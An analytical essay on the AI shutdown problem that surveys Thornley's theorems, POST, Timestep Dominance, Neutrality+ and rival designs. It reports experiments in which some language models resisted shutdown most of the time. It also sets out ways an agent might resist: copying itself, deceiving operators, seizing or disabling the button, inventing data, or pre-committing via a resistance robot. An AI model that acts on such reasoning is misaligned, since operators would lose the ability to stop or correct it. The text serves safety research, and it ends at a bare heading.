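Nate Soares and three co-authors posed the shutdown problem in 2015 as part of the larger problem of designing *corrigible* agents. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises their conditions for corrigibility in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

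Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, concentrates on a narrower task, which is to design an agent that

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
2. does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent that did nothing could meet the first two conditions, so the difficulty is in meeting all three. Some existing systems, such as DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, meet all three because they have no information about being shut down and no way to prevent it. But an agent that understands its situation, and can send messages or copy itself to other servers, may be able to resist. Many goals would also give it a reason to resist. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which cannot do so once it has been turned off.

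There is some evidence that language models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. This suggests that the models may have been confused about which instruction took priority, so the experiment is weak evidence that they preferred to keep running. The theoretical case for expecting resistance rests on what a useful agent has to prefer.

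### Two long trajectories and a short one

A *trajectory* is a course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. Suppose an agent's job is to make money. L₂ is a long trajectory in which it makes $2, L₁ is an equally long one in which it makes $1, and S is a shorter trajectory. A useful agent will prefer L₂ to L₁ (L₂ ≻ L₁). If its preferences are also complete and transitive, it can lack a preference between S and L₁ or between S and L₂, but not both.

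To prove this, suppose the agent lacks a preference between S and L₁ and also between S and L₂. Complete preferences contain no gaps, so the agent must be indifferent in both cases:

L₂ ~ S and S ~ L₁

Transitivity then gives L₂ ~ L₁, which contradicts L₂ ≻ L₁. The agent therefore has a preference between S and at least one long trajectory. This gives it a reason to delay shutdown if it prefers the long trajectory, or to hasten shutdown if it prefers S.

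The problem grows with the number of distinctions the agent makes. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before shutdown, and always prefers more facts when the length is the same. With one short length and one long one, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory. Each short trajectory can be tied with at most one long one, because two long ones tied with it would also be tied with each other. So at most 6 pairs can be ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. If it could discover between 0 and 99 facts, it would have a preference in at least 99% of the pairs.

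### What the agent will pay for

John Wentworth reaches a similar conclusion by asking how operators want the agent to spend its resources. Let A₁ and A₂ be outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, and B an outcome in which someone presses it. The agent should spend resources to turn A₁ into A₂, because that is its job. It should not spend resources to move from A₁ or A₂ to B, or back, because that would mean spending them to influence whether the button is pressed. Under the payment test for revealed preferences, this pattern indicates a preferential gap.

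The argument needs either small payments or a wide range of outcomes. Suppose an agent with complete preferences values A₁ at 0, B at 0.5 and A₂ at 1, and every change costs it 0.6. The agent will pay to turn A₁ into A₂, but it will never pay to affect the button, because doing so would gain it only 0.5. If the unpressed outcomes instead run from 0 to 5, the value of B must differ from one end of the range by at least 2.5, so the agent will pay 0.6 to affect the button. Wentworth therefore assumes that the agent has opportunities to move between many different pairs of outcomes.

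### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley's First Theorem connects an agent's preferences to what it does about the button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing or try to cause it. These actions change the chance that the button is pressed, say from 50% to 10% or 90%, and affect nothing else that the agent cares about. The theorem has six assumptions:

- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two gambles does not depend on which other options it has.
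- *Backward Induction*: the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present actions.
- *Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*: the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- *Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries*: moving probability between parts of a gamble that the agent ranks equally leaves it indifferent.
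- *Transitivity*.
- *Better Chances*: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed to what happens if it is pressed will reliably try to prevent it from being pressed. With the numbers above, preventing this raises the chance of the preferred result from 50% to 90%. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to get the button pressed.

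The Second Theorem extends the short proof about trajectories to gambles, assuming Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness. An agent that meets these conditions can lack a preference between two gambles only by being indifferent, so improving or worsening either gamble gives it a preference. An agent that makes enough distinctions to be useful will therefore often have a preference about the button, and by the First Theorem it will act on that preference.

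The Third Theorem suggests that designers cannot count on an agent to leave the shutdown button alone just because manipulating it usually takes time or energy. The theorem keeps the assumptions of the Second Theorem and adds *Pareto Indifference*, which makes the agent indifferent between trajectories that have the same utility at every step and end at the same time. It also assumes the agent is patient enough to give up utility at one step for enough extra utility later. For every such trade, the agent is then willing to sacrifice utility early on either to prevent or to cause a later shutdown.

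For example, suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it is also indifferent between discovering nothing at a step and being shut down at the start of it. Writing each trajectory as a list of facts discovered, its preferences are

⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ ~ ⟨50, shutdown⟩

By transitivity, the agent prefers the first trajectory to the last. It would give up 50 facts to avoid being shut down at the second step, and a more patient agent would give up more. Designers could train an impatient agent instead, but Thornley points out that impatience also makes an agent less useful.

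Designers must make an agent violate at least one assumption to be sure that it will leave the button alone. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of achieving this by training the agent to dislike manipulating the button. An agent that has learned not to block a person's path to the button might still mislead that person, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. An unusually good opportunity might also outweigh its aversion.

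It is also not always clear what counts as manipulation. One reader of Wentworth's argument imagined a money-making AI that persuades the government to pay a stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. This makes the AI's owner money but also gives the owner a reason not to turn it off.

Thornley's later proposal gives up the assumption of completeness. The First Theorem does not assume completeness, but it predicts manipulation only when the agent has a preference between what happens if the button is pressed and what happens if it is not. If the agent has a preferential gap between the two, Better Chances implies that it also has no preference between leaving the button alone and manipulating it without giving anything up. The agent then has no motive to interfere, but it might still do so at random unless it has some reason not to.

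### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's condition is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or *POST*. An agent that satisfies it has a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, and may have any preferences between trajectories of the same length. In the example of the fact-finding agent, preferences that satisfy POST differ from complete ones only between trajectories of different lengths.

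| Pairs of trajectories | Number | Complete preferences | POST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | 15 | A preference in every pair | A preference in every pair |
| Both long | 15 | A preference in every pair | A preference in every pair |
| One short, one long | 36 | A preference in at least 30 pairs | A gap in every pair |

Indifference could not replace preferential gaps, because an agent indifferent between every short trajectory and every long one would not care how many facts it discovered.

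POST requires preferential gaps that remain however much either option is improved. For example, the agent has no preference between a long trajectory with a million discoveries and a short one with none.

Thorstad thinks this makes the agent less useful. He compares it to someone who concludes that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning leaves out the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. An agent that does as well as it can for each length of time it might run, but disregards its own effect on that length, may pass up an easy way to keep running and accomplish far more. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. It seems most serious when only the agent can keep itself running, for instance by recharging its battery. If operators decide when to stop it, they can let it run for as long as its work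 is worth having.

### Trading probability through the button

POST removes any preference about when shutdown comes, but completing the agent's preferences would reintroduce such preferences, even without overturning any existing ones. Suppose the button stays unpressed in outcomes A₁ and A₂, and someone presses it in B. The agent strictly prefers A₂ to A₁ but has not ranked B against either. If it leaves the button alone, there is a 10% chance of A₂, a 40% chance of A₁ and a 50% chance of B.

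Now suppose the agent adds the preferences B ≻ A₁ and A₂ ≻ B. The result, A₂ ≻ B ≻ A₁, is a preserving completion. The agent has a reason to cause the button to be pressed when it expects A₁, and to prevent the press when doing so would lead to A₂. Suppose it gets the chance to do each 30% of the time.

| If the agent left the button alone | What the agent does | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
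| A₂ | Nothing | A₂ | 10% |
| A₁ | Nothing | A₁ | 10% |
| A₁ | Causes the pressing | B | 30% |
| B | Prevents the pressing | A₂ | 30% |
| B | Nothing | B | 20% |

The chances are now 40% for A₂, 10% for A₁ and still 50% for B. The agent has moved 30 percentage points of probability from A₁ to A₂, which is an improvement by its original preferences. The exchange is of the same kind as in the randomised pizza contract, with B in place of anchovy.

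The overall chance that the button is pressed hasn't changed, but the agent interferes with the button 60% of the time. Before the trade, the operators always got the result they chose, whereas now they get it only 40% of the time, when the agent does nothing. They would do better with a button controlled by a fair coin toss, which would match their choice half the time.

A shutdown button is supposed to let operators decide in which circumstances the agent stops. They might want to press it because they have noticed something going wrong, and in this example the agent prevents them from pressing it in 30 of every 50 such cases. If the agent presses the button in 30 other cases, when they wanted it to continue, that does not make up for this.

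Wentworth worries that an agent might make this trade, or commit itself to making it, because the trade leaves it better off according to the preferences its designers gave it. POST alone does not rule this out, since it covers trajectories and the trade is a choice between gambles. Thornley therefore adds Timestep Dominance, a principle about gambles that relies on manipulation having some disadvantage to the agent.

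### Keeping preferences complete

Other designs are meant to make an agent accept shutdown without giving it preferential gaps. Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference* adds a correction to the agent's utility function so that its expected utility is always the same whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. If the agent expects 10 units of utility with the button unpressed and 2 with it pressed, the correction adds 8 to the utility of the pressed case. If a new opportunity raises the utility of the unpressed case to 12, the correction rises to 10.

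The agent's ranking of two outcomes then depends on what other options it had, so it violates Option Set Independence. Thornley thinks the approach has some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents still fail to be shutdownable. An exactly indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, but neither does an agent with a preferential gap.

A designer could also make shutdown the agent's goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where they are zero. The agent shuts down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. The designer could keep the shutdown button out of the agent's reach until it has done some work, but the agent might then find that it can get people to press the button sooner by alarming them.

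Thorstad suggests that an agent could have complete preferences that respond to requests. He extends Thornley's model with an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing would be dangerous, so an agent that cares about the danger may come to prefer shutdown. If the agent also values doing what people ask, it is not indifferent to manipulating the button after a request, and one of the First Theorem's assumptions fails.

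This is a good objection to treating the theorem as proof that capable agents will resist shutdown. It is less useful to a designer who wants the button as a safeguard, because it assumes the agent already cares about what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent can be imperfectly aligned and still care enough to heed an urgent warning of catastrophe.

### Incomplete human preferences and strict priority for shutdown

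*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines incomplete preferences with a different solution to the shutdown problem. In its model, a robot's only aim is to maximise a person's utility, which the robot has to learn from the preferences she reports. The robot can carry out a new action, keep things as they are, or defer to her. If it defers, she can approve the action or switch the robot off.

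The robot loses nothing by deferring to the human if she never makes mistakes. If she does, it defers only if it is uncertain about her utility. Suppose the robot is sure that the action is worth 10 to her and the status quo 6, and that she picks the better one 80% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, which is less than the 10 from acting, so the robot acts without asking.

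People may have incomplete preferences because they cannot compare some options. Companies often train language models on data from people who have to say which of two answers is better. Someone who cannot compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow, so she will seem to make mistakes even if she is perfectly rational. A robot that is certain about her utility will therefore never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if she can report that two options are incomparable and the robot learns several utility functions instead of one. Deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the robot's other options.

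These gaps are in the person's preferences, and the robot has them only because it adopts her aims. They don't have to be between trajectories of different lengths, so the result supports incomplete preferences in AI systems but not POST.

Benavoli and colleagues propose a complete ranking for the shutdown problem. They want the robot never to block a shutdown the person has asked for or cause one she hasn't. They also want its preferences about shutdown and about its task to be independent of each other. They prove that a robot can meet all these conditions, whatever its task, only if the value it places on shutting down depends on her instruction.

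One way to get a robot to accept shutdown is to give it a bonus for obeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 15 outweighs anything the robot could gain by disobeying. But with three such tasks, it could gain up to 30, and the bonus would be too small. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but every obedient action would then have infinite value, so the robot would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

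Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a *lexicographic* ranking, which orders actions by obedience first and uses task value only to break ties. Such preferences are called *non-Archimedean* because no amount of task value can add up to the value of obeying. Like the preferences of the agent that puts any chance of saving a life above any sum of money, they violate continuity but have no preferential gaps.

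Language models do not reliably follow an order of priority like this. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message.

In this model, the person's instruction is fixed before the robot acts, so the model does not cover a robot that talks her out of giving it, which a robot might do if it could accomplish more by staying on. Strict priorities also cause trouble under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues observe that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, because any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think an instruction to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this difficulty, but they leave how to build a lexicographic ranking into a real system for later work.

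## Whether completion that keeps strict preferences would leave shutdown acceptable

An agent that satisfies POST starts with no preference about when it shuts down, but it might later form one through repeated choice, by contract or by rewriting itself. Thornley thinks it could do so and still accept shutdown. When Wentworth raised trammelling as an objection, Thornley replied that trammelling turns preferential gaps into strict preferences but doesn't overturn strict preferences the agent already has. If the agent strictly prefers leaving its shutdown button alone to interfering with it, that preference should survive.

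POST does not imply this preference, because it applies to trajectories and not to gambles. Thornley's reply therefore works only for completions that satisfy a further principle about gambles.

### Timestep Dominance

Suppose time comes in steps and the agent gains some utility at each step until shutdown. The sum of these gains is the trajectory's total. One gamble *timestep-dominates* another if

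1. for every time at which shutdown might come, its expected total given shutdown at that time is at least as high as the other's, and
2. for at least one such time, it is higher.

Both gambles must allow shutdown at the same times, or some of these comparisons would be impossible. *Timestep Dominance* is the principle that an agent strictly prefers one gamble to another if the first timestep-dominates the second.

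In Thornley's main example, an agent can leave its button alone (Leave) or block it (Block). Blocking reduces utility by 1 unit at the first step, but makes the agent likely to run for a second step, which is worth 2 units.

| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Total if shutdown comes early | 1 (90% chance) | 0 (10% chance) |
| Total if shutdown comes late | 3 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) |
| Expected total | 1.2 | 1.8 |

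An agent that maximised its expected total would block the button. An agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance would leave it alone, because Leave scores higher than Block whether shutdown is early (1 to 0) or late (3 to 2). Each comparison holds the time of shutdown fixed, so it doesn't matter that Block makes late shutdown more likely.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls a closely related principle *Neutrality*. It compares gambles by the agent's own preferences given each trajectory length, without adding up utilities. A further assumption, *Resisting Shutdown is Costly*, connects Neutrality to shutdown. It states that for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing shutdown that the agent weakly prefers given each length and strictly prefers given at least one. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, because resisting takes time, energy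 or computing power that the agent could use for what it values.

Considering each shutdown time separately resembles the mistake of Thorstad's tax evader, who ignores how his choice affects his chance of going to jail. Thornley discusses a similar case from the philosopher James M. Joyce, in which a car owner refuses to pay $10 for protection even though paying would make a smashed windscreen much less likely. Thornley argues that the owner's reasoning fails because she prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping her money and having a smashed one. The agent, by contrast, does not prefer blocking the button and running longer to leaving it alone and stopping early.

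This reply works only while the agent has a preferential gap between the longer and shorter trajectories. If the agent completes its preferences and ranks the longer trajectory higher, it may still strictly prefer Leave to Block, but it is then like a car owner who refuses to pay. A completion can therefore keep this strict preference while removing Thornley's reason for thinking it sensible.

### Can repeated choice fill the gap?

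The relevant gap is between ⟨1, shutdown⟩, a possible result of Leave, and ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩, a possible result of Block. Thornley calls these *sublotteries*, meaning parts of a gamble with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. The agent might seem to have a reason to block the button if repeated choice led it to prefer the longer trajectory.

Thornley argues that repeated choice will not do this. Trammelling affects only options that the agent actually chooses between. The agent would choose between these two trajectories alone only if it were certain that one action leads to early shutdown and the other to late shutdown. But it would face Leave and Block afterwards only if it thought that either action could lead to shutdown at either time.

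An agent that updates its probabilities in the standard way cannot make this change. When it learns some evidence E, its new probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H and E) / P(E)

If an agent gives H zero probability, updating on evidence leaves that probability at zero. So if the agent is certain that an action will bring late shutdown, then once it has taken that action, no evidence can raise its probability of early shutdown above zero. A competent agent would also avoid becoming certain. Thornley points out that an agent that gave some trajectory length zero probability might bet everything it had against that length, even with nothing to win.

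Thornley presented the argument about sublotteries as new thinking and was not yet confident in it. The argument seems sound for an agent working in the world. Designers may offer choices between known lengths during training, but they would then be training the agent to choose at random.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, Petersen's rule for surprises leads to the same conclusion more directly. Suppose the agent has passed up an option it prefers to Leave. Since it prefers Leave to Block, it also prefers that option to Block. So whenever the rule forbids Leave, it also forbids Block.

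Neither argument covers an agent that fills the gaps in its preferences without first facing the choices. For example, an agent that adopts a utility function ranks every pair of trajectories at once, including pairs it will never have to choose between.

### Completing with a utility function

No expected-utility completion can keep every strict preference that Timestep Dominance requires. The following proof uses the same kind of choice as Leave and Block, but it is not Thornley's.

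Suppose the completed agent gives a long trajectory a utility d units higher than a short one. If it leaves the button alone, it gets the long trajectory with probability p and the short one otherwise. If it interferes, the probability of the long trajectory rises to q, but the agent loses c units of utility whenever shutdown comes. Leaving the button alone timestep-dominates interfering, since it is better by c at both times. But the expected utility of interfering exceeds that of leaving the button alone by

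(q − p)d − c

So the agent interferes whenever c is less than (q − p)d. In the example, d is 2 and q − p is 0.8, so the agent would block the button whenever c is less than 1.6. Here c is 1, which is below that threshold by 0.6, the difference between 1.8 and 1.2.

If the completion instead ranks the long trajectory below the short one, the agent will accept a loss, if it is small enough, to make early shutdown more likely. To avoid both results, the completion would have to rank every long trajectory equal to every short one, which would make all the long trajectories equal to one another. So any expected-utility completion that keeps the agent's preferences between long trajectories gives it a reason to prevent or cause shutdown when the loss is small enough. A loss can always be that small, because even a tiny chance of a worse trajectory of the same length counts as one.

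Such a completion may keep all the agent's strict preferences between trajectories, but it overturns preferences between gambles, such as the preference for Leave over Block. The agent's preferences before the completion therefore matter. If designers had instilled only POST, the agent could become an expected-utility maximiser without overturning any of its preferences, and would then block its button. The same change would overturn strict preferences if the designers had also instilled Timestep Dominance.

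Designers might sometimes wish for the expected-utility completion. Thornley describes a money-making agent that can work or steal. Working earns $1 and brings a 1% chance of early shutdown, while stealing earns $2 and brings a 99% chance. If the agent isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 whether it worked or stole. Neutrality requires stealing, because stealing earns more both if shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) and if it comes late ($102 rather than $101). Yet the agent can expect to earn $100 in total by working and only $3 by stealing.

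An expected-utility maximiser would choose to work rather than steal. But suppose that in a second case, an agent can earn $2 by concentrating on its task, or $1 while disabling its shutdown button, with the same chances of shutdown as in the first case. The sums of money and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent that ranks gambles only by these must either steal in the first case or disable the button in the second. Thornley accepts the stealing because the operators can shut the agent down and retrain it. If they teach it to dislike illegal actions enough to lower the first-step value of stealing from 2 to 0, it will prefer to work.

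### Fixed weights on shutdown times

The agent can complete its preferences without violating Timestep Dominance if it ignores how likely each shutdown time is. It takes the expected total given shutdown at each possible time, multiplies it by a fixed positive weight for that time, and adds up the results. With equal weights of one half, the scores are

Leave: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2
Block: ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

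This works for every case of timestep dominance, for the same reason that positive weights on pay and enjoyment preserved every strict preference in the careers example.

The method can also rank gambles that allow shutdown at different times, if the agent rescales the weights of the possible times to add to 1. The trajectory ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩ then scores 2, and ⟨1, shutdown⟩ scores 1. The agent now prefers the longer trajectory, so it no longer satisfies POST, but it still chooses Leave over Block. Adding a preference between the two trajectories therefore does not by itself make the agent resist shutdown. It would resist if it were certain that leaving the button alone meant early shutdown and blocking it meant late shutdown, which is why Thornley's point about certainty matters.

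The table compares several kinds of completion.

| How the agent completes its preferences | Leave or Block | Preferences required by Timestep Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Any way that preserves its strict preferences between gambles, including Timestep Dominance | Leave | All kept |
| Expected utility, with each trajectory's total as its utility | Block | Some reversed |
| Fixed positive weights on shutdown times | Leave | All kept |
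| Lowest expected total given any shutdown time | Leave | Some reduced to indifference |

The last method ranks Leave above Block in this example because Leave's lowest result is 1 and Block's is 0. But it would rank a gamble that gives 1 or 3 equal to one that gives 1 or 2, although the first timestep-dominates the second.

A drawback of weighting the shutdown times is that the ranking violates independence. Thornley gives an example with three gambles. X has an 80% chance of early shutdown, and pays $1 if shutdown comes early and $6 in total if it comes late. Y involves some resistance, so it has only a 20% chance of early shutdown, and pays $1 if shutdown comes early and $5 in total if it comes late. Z pays $1, and shutdown certainly comes late. The agent compares X with Y, and then an even chance of X or Z with an even chance of Y or Z.

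| Gamble | Chance of early shutdown | Expected total given early shutdown | Expected total given late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | $1 | $6 |
| Y | 20% | $1 | $5 |
| Half X, half Z | 40% | $1 | $1.83 |
| Half Y, half Z | 10% | $1 | $2.78 |

X timestep-dominates Y, but the mixture containing Y timestep-dominates the mixture containing X. Independence requires the agent to rank the mixtures in the same order as X and Y. The order reverses because Z adds many cases of late shutdown in which the agent earns only $1. These cases lower the average more in the mixture with X, since X itself rarely leads to late shutdown.

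Timestep Dominance alone requires both of these preferences, so any completion that respects it must violate independence, whatever weights the agent uses. Since expected utility requires independence, this is a second proof that no expected-utility completion can respect Timestep Dominance.

### Neutrality+

Thornley reaches a ranking like the weighted one from assumptions about preferences. The agent satisfies *Neutrality+* if it meets the following condition. Take any two gambles X and Y that give positive probability to the same finite set I of trajectory lengths. Write Xᵢ for what X gives on condition that the trajectory has length i, and uᵢ for the agent's utility function over gambles of that length. If

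Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ), summing over every length i in I,

then the agent reliably chooses X over Y. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when shutdown comes, although it may know perfectly well that it can.

The derivation starts from Neutrality, which Thornley proves from two conditions:

- *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries*, or *POSL*: the agent has preferences only between gambles that give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths.
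- *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*, or *ILPACS*: if the agent has no preference between the possible results of a gamble, it prefers not to pay to move probability among them.

Designers might expect an agent to satisfy ILPACS because ordinary training should discourage it from wasting its user's money. For example, if a barista is equally likely to give a coffee-fetching agent either of two identical cups, training should discourage the agent from bribing the barista to favour the cup on the right. By POSL, the agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, so ILPACS makes it unwilling to give anything up to change their chances.

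POSL follows from POST and three other conditions. One is Negative Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson reject for agents with preferential gaps. Thornley thinks designers could also train agents to satisfy POSL directly, so the proposal does not depend on Negative Dominance.

To get from Neutrality to Neutrality+, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences among gambles of any single length satisfy the expected-utility axioms. The agent must also have transitive preferences and satisfy two other conditions:

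- The *Ramsey Yardstick* puts the utility functions for different lengths on a common scale. The agent is indifferent between an even chance of a gain in a short trajectory or no gain in a long one, and an even chance of no gain in the short one or a gain in the long one, exactly when the two gains count equally.
- *Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries* is a weak form of independence. If two gambles give each trajectory length the same probability, then the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent between equal mixtures of each with any third gamble.

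Independence failed in the earlier example because X and Y gave different chances of early shutdown, and this weaker condition does not cover such cases.

A choice about investing shows how the proof works. *Exploit* earns $1 immediately and nothing later, and *Invest* earns nothing immediately and $3 at the next step, if the agent is still running. Given early shutdown, Exploit earns $1 and Invest earns nothing. Given late shutdown, Exploit earns $1 and Invest earns $3. Neutrality does not settle the choice, since each does better given one of the shutdown times. We can link Invest to Exploit with two other gambles in which early and late shutdown are equally likely:

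| Gamble | Value given early shutdown | Value given late shutdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Slightly worse than Invest | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| The same sum, rebalanced | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neutrality implies that the agent prefers Invest to the gamble in the second row. The Ramsey Yardstick implies that it is indifferent between the second and third rows, because moving 1.2 units from late shutdown to early shutdown leaves the sum unchanged. Neutrality also implies that it prefers the third row to Exploit, so by transitivity it prefers Invest to Exploit. If there are more than two lengths, the agent repeats the rebalancing, and the weaker form of independence implies that it is indifferent to each change.

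An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ does not have to act as though all lengths were equally likely. Designers can choose the scales so that an extra dollar in trajectories of one length counts as much as 50 cents in those of another. The agent then acts as though the first length were half as likely as the second. These scales work like the fixed weights on shutdown times, so the agent does not adjust its plans when it learns that shutdown is probably near. It might keep making long-term investments the day before its operators plan to turn it off.

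Neutrality+ ranks every pair of gambles with the same possible trajectory lengths. Thornley argues that competent agents, once deployed, will always face such pairs, so their preferences will be complete over the options they have. The preference gaps between trajectories of different lengths serve their purpose in training, where the agent learns from them not to give anything up to change its chances of shutdown.

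Thornley's reply to Wentworth therefore becomes simpler in one respect. If the agent has no preferential gaps between the options it faces, there are none for repeated choice to fill. But the argument from POSL and ILPACS is less secure after a further completion. Once the agent prefers long trajectories to short ones, ILPACS no longer rules out giving something up to make long ones more likely. The agent preferred Leave to Block because it had a gap between long and short trajectories, and it may not keep that preference once the gap is filled.

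### A reason to overturn the preference

The example that violates independence creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether the agent gets to choose between X and Y or receives Z. If the agent gets the choice, it will take X, since X timestep-dominates Y. Before the toss, however, it would rather commit to Y, which raises its expected total given late shutdown from $1.83 to $2.78. So it has a reason to make itself prefer Y, the option that involves resistance, to X.

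This would overturn a strict preference, so Thornley's point that trammelling only fills gaps does not apply. Thornley had earlier suggested that Timestep Dominance might keep the agent from filling its preferential gaps, because filling them would have some downside and bring no gain given any shutdown time. The example shows that an agent can sometimes gain by changing its preferences, given late shutdown.

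Nate Soares and colleagues had already identified this problem, which they called *managing the news*. An agent arranges to resist shutdown if it gets good news, or to cause shutdown if it gets bad news. The probability-trading example works the same way. Trading probability through the button raises the agent's chance of a good result from 20% to 80% conditional on nobody pressing the button, and changes nothing conditional on somebody pressing it. If pressing the button means early shutdown and interference has no downside for the agent, Timestep Dominance requires the trade.

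If the agent loses something by interfering with the shutdown button even when shutdown comes early, neither interfering nor leaving the button alone timestep-dominates the other. A reader of Thornley's reply to Wentworth objected that the principle then permits the agent to leave the button alone but doesn't require it. Under Neutrality+, the agent has to weigh what it gains by interfering against what it loses.

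Thornley works through a case in which a money-making agent could build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf. There is a 50% chance that the agent will learn it will earn nothing more but run until the later of two shutdown times. Otherwise, it will learn that it will probably shut down at the earlier time, but will earn an extra $3 if it doesn't. The robot would act only after this second kind of news, and would reduce the overall chance of early shutdown from 40% to 10%.

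| | Given early shutdown | Given late shutdown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Robot at no cost | $2 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Robot for 25 cents | $1.75 | $3.08 | $4.83 |
| Robot for $1 | $1 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

The agent builds the robot if it is free, and refuses if it costs $1. At 25 cents, a price not in Thornley's example, Neutrality allows either choice, but Neutrality+ with equal scales requires the agent to build it. The agent would pay up to about 41 cents.

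Thornley gives several reasons not to expect much trouble. The agent has to bind itself in advance, by building a robot or rewriting itself, because once the good news arrives, resisting would only make things worse by the agent's own preferences. The agent may find it hard to bind itself this way, and designers can make it harder. If a secret method is even slightly worse for the agent than an obvious one, Neutrality requires the obvious one, even if using it makes immediate shutdown 99% likely instead of 1% likely. The operators would then see what the agent was doing.

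The agent might also find it easiest to arrange its own immediate shutdown after anything but the best news. This removes the bad cases from the averages for later shutdown times and leaves the agent little to gain by resisting shutdown in the good cases. Thornley regards this as fairly harmless, though an agent that shut itself down after most news would not be very useful.

These replies depend on how much the agent would lose in practice by resisting or modifying itself. They give designers reason for optimism but do not restore the simple guarantee that the agent will never want to overturn its preference for allowing shutdown.

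### Resistance that costs nothing or costs only later

The same reader also listed ways in which an agent might resist without giving up anything it values:

- An agent with spare computing power could use it to seize control of the button.
- An agent writing a long-term plan could take some effort away from the plan, which would matter only if it ran long enough to carry the plan out.
- An agent could mislead its operators by inventing data, which might be cheaper than collecting real data.
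- An agent could let the button break, which would be cheaper than repairing it.

If resisting shutdown would leave the agent neither better nor worse off at any shutdown time, Timestep Dominance does not require the agent to allow shutdown. Neutrality+ gives resisting and allowing shutdown the same score, so the agent might choose either. We therefore can't guarantee that the agent will allow shutdown, though it has no reason to make an effort to resist.

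A loss that appears only later is usually enough to keep the agent from blocking the button. If leaving the button alone gave 1 under early shutdown and 3 under late shutdown, and blocking it gave 1 and 2.9, leaving it alone would still timestep-dominate blocking it. The long-term plan is a problem when the agent can also arrange for late shutdown in the cases that go well, because its gain from doing so might exceed its later loss. It would then lose nothing given early shutdown and gain given late shutdown, so Timestep Dominance would require it to seize the button.

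Thornley suggests that designers add their own deterrents, for instance by training the agent to dislike resisting shutdown or by promising not to trade with agents that resist. Such a dislike may be enough to break a tie even if it is too weak and unreliable to serve as the main safeguard. It seems less likely to help when resisting saves the agent effort, as when it invents data or leaves the button unrepaired, because the dislike then has to outweigh the effort saved.

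An agent can also resist shutdown by accident. For example, an agent that wants to make paperclips might build its factory over the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley recommends several independent ways of shutting the agent down, since the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

In another case, successful resistance gives the agent evidence that it is powerful. Suppose that, if shut down late, it expects to make 10 paperclips if it resisted and 3 if it didn't. If shut down early, it expects to make none if it resisted and 1 if it didn't. Neutrality does not settle the choice, but under Neutrality+ with equal scales, the agent prefers to resist because the paperclips sum to 10 for resisting and 4 for not resisting.

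Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expects 11 paperclips when it survives that way, it will choose the weaker form of resistance, which raises its chance of late shutdown only from 10% to 10.01%. Thornley also thinks that surviving without resisting would be good news, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent continue.

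### Huge gains, tiny losses and near misses

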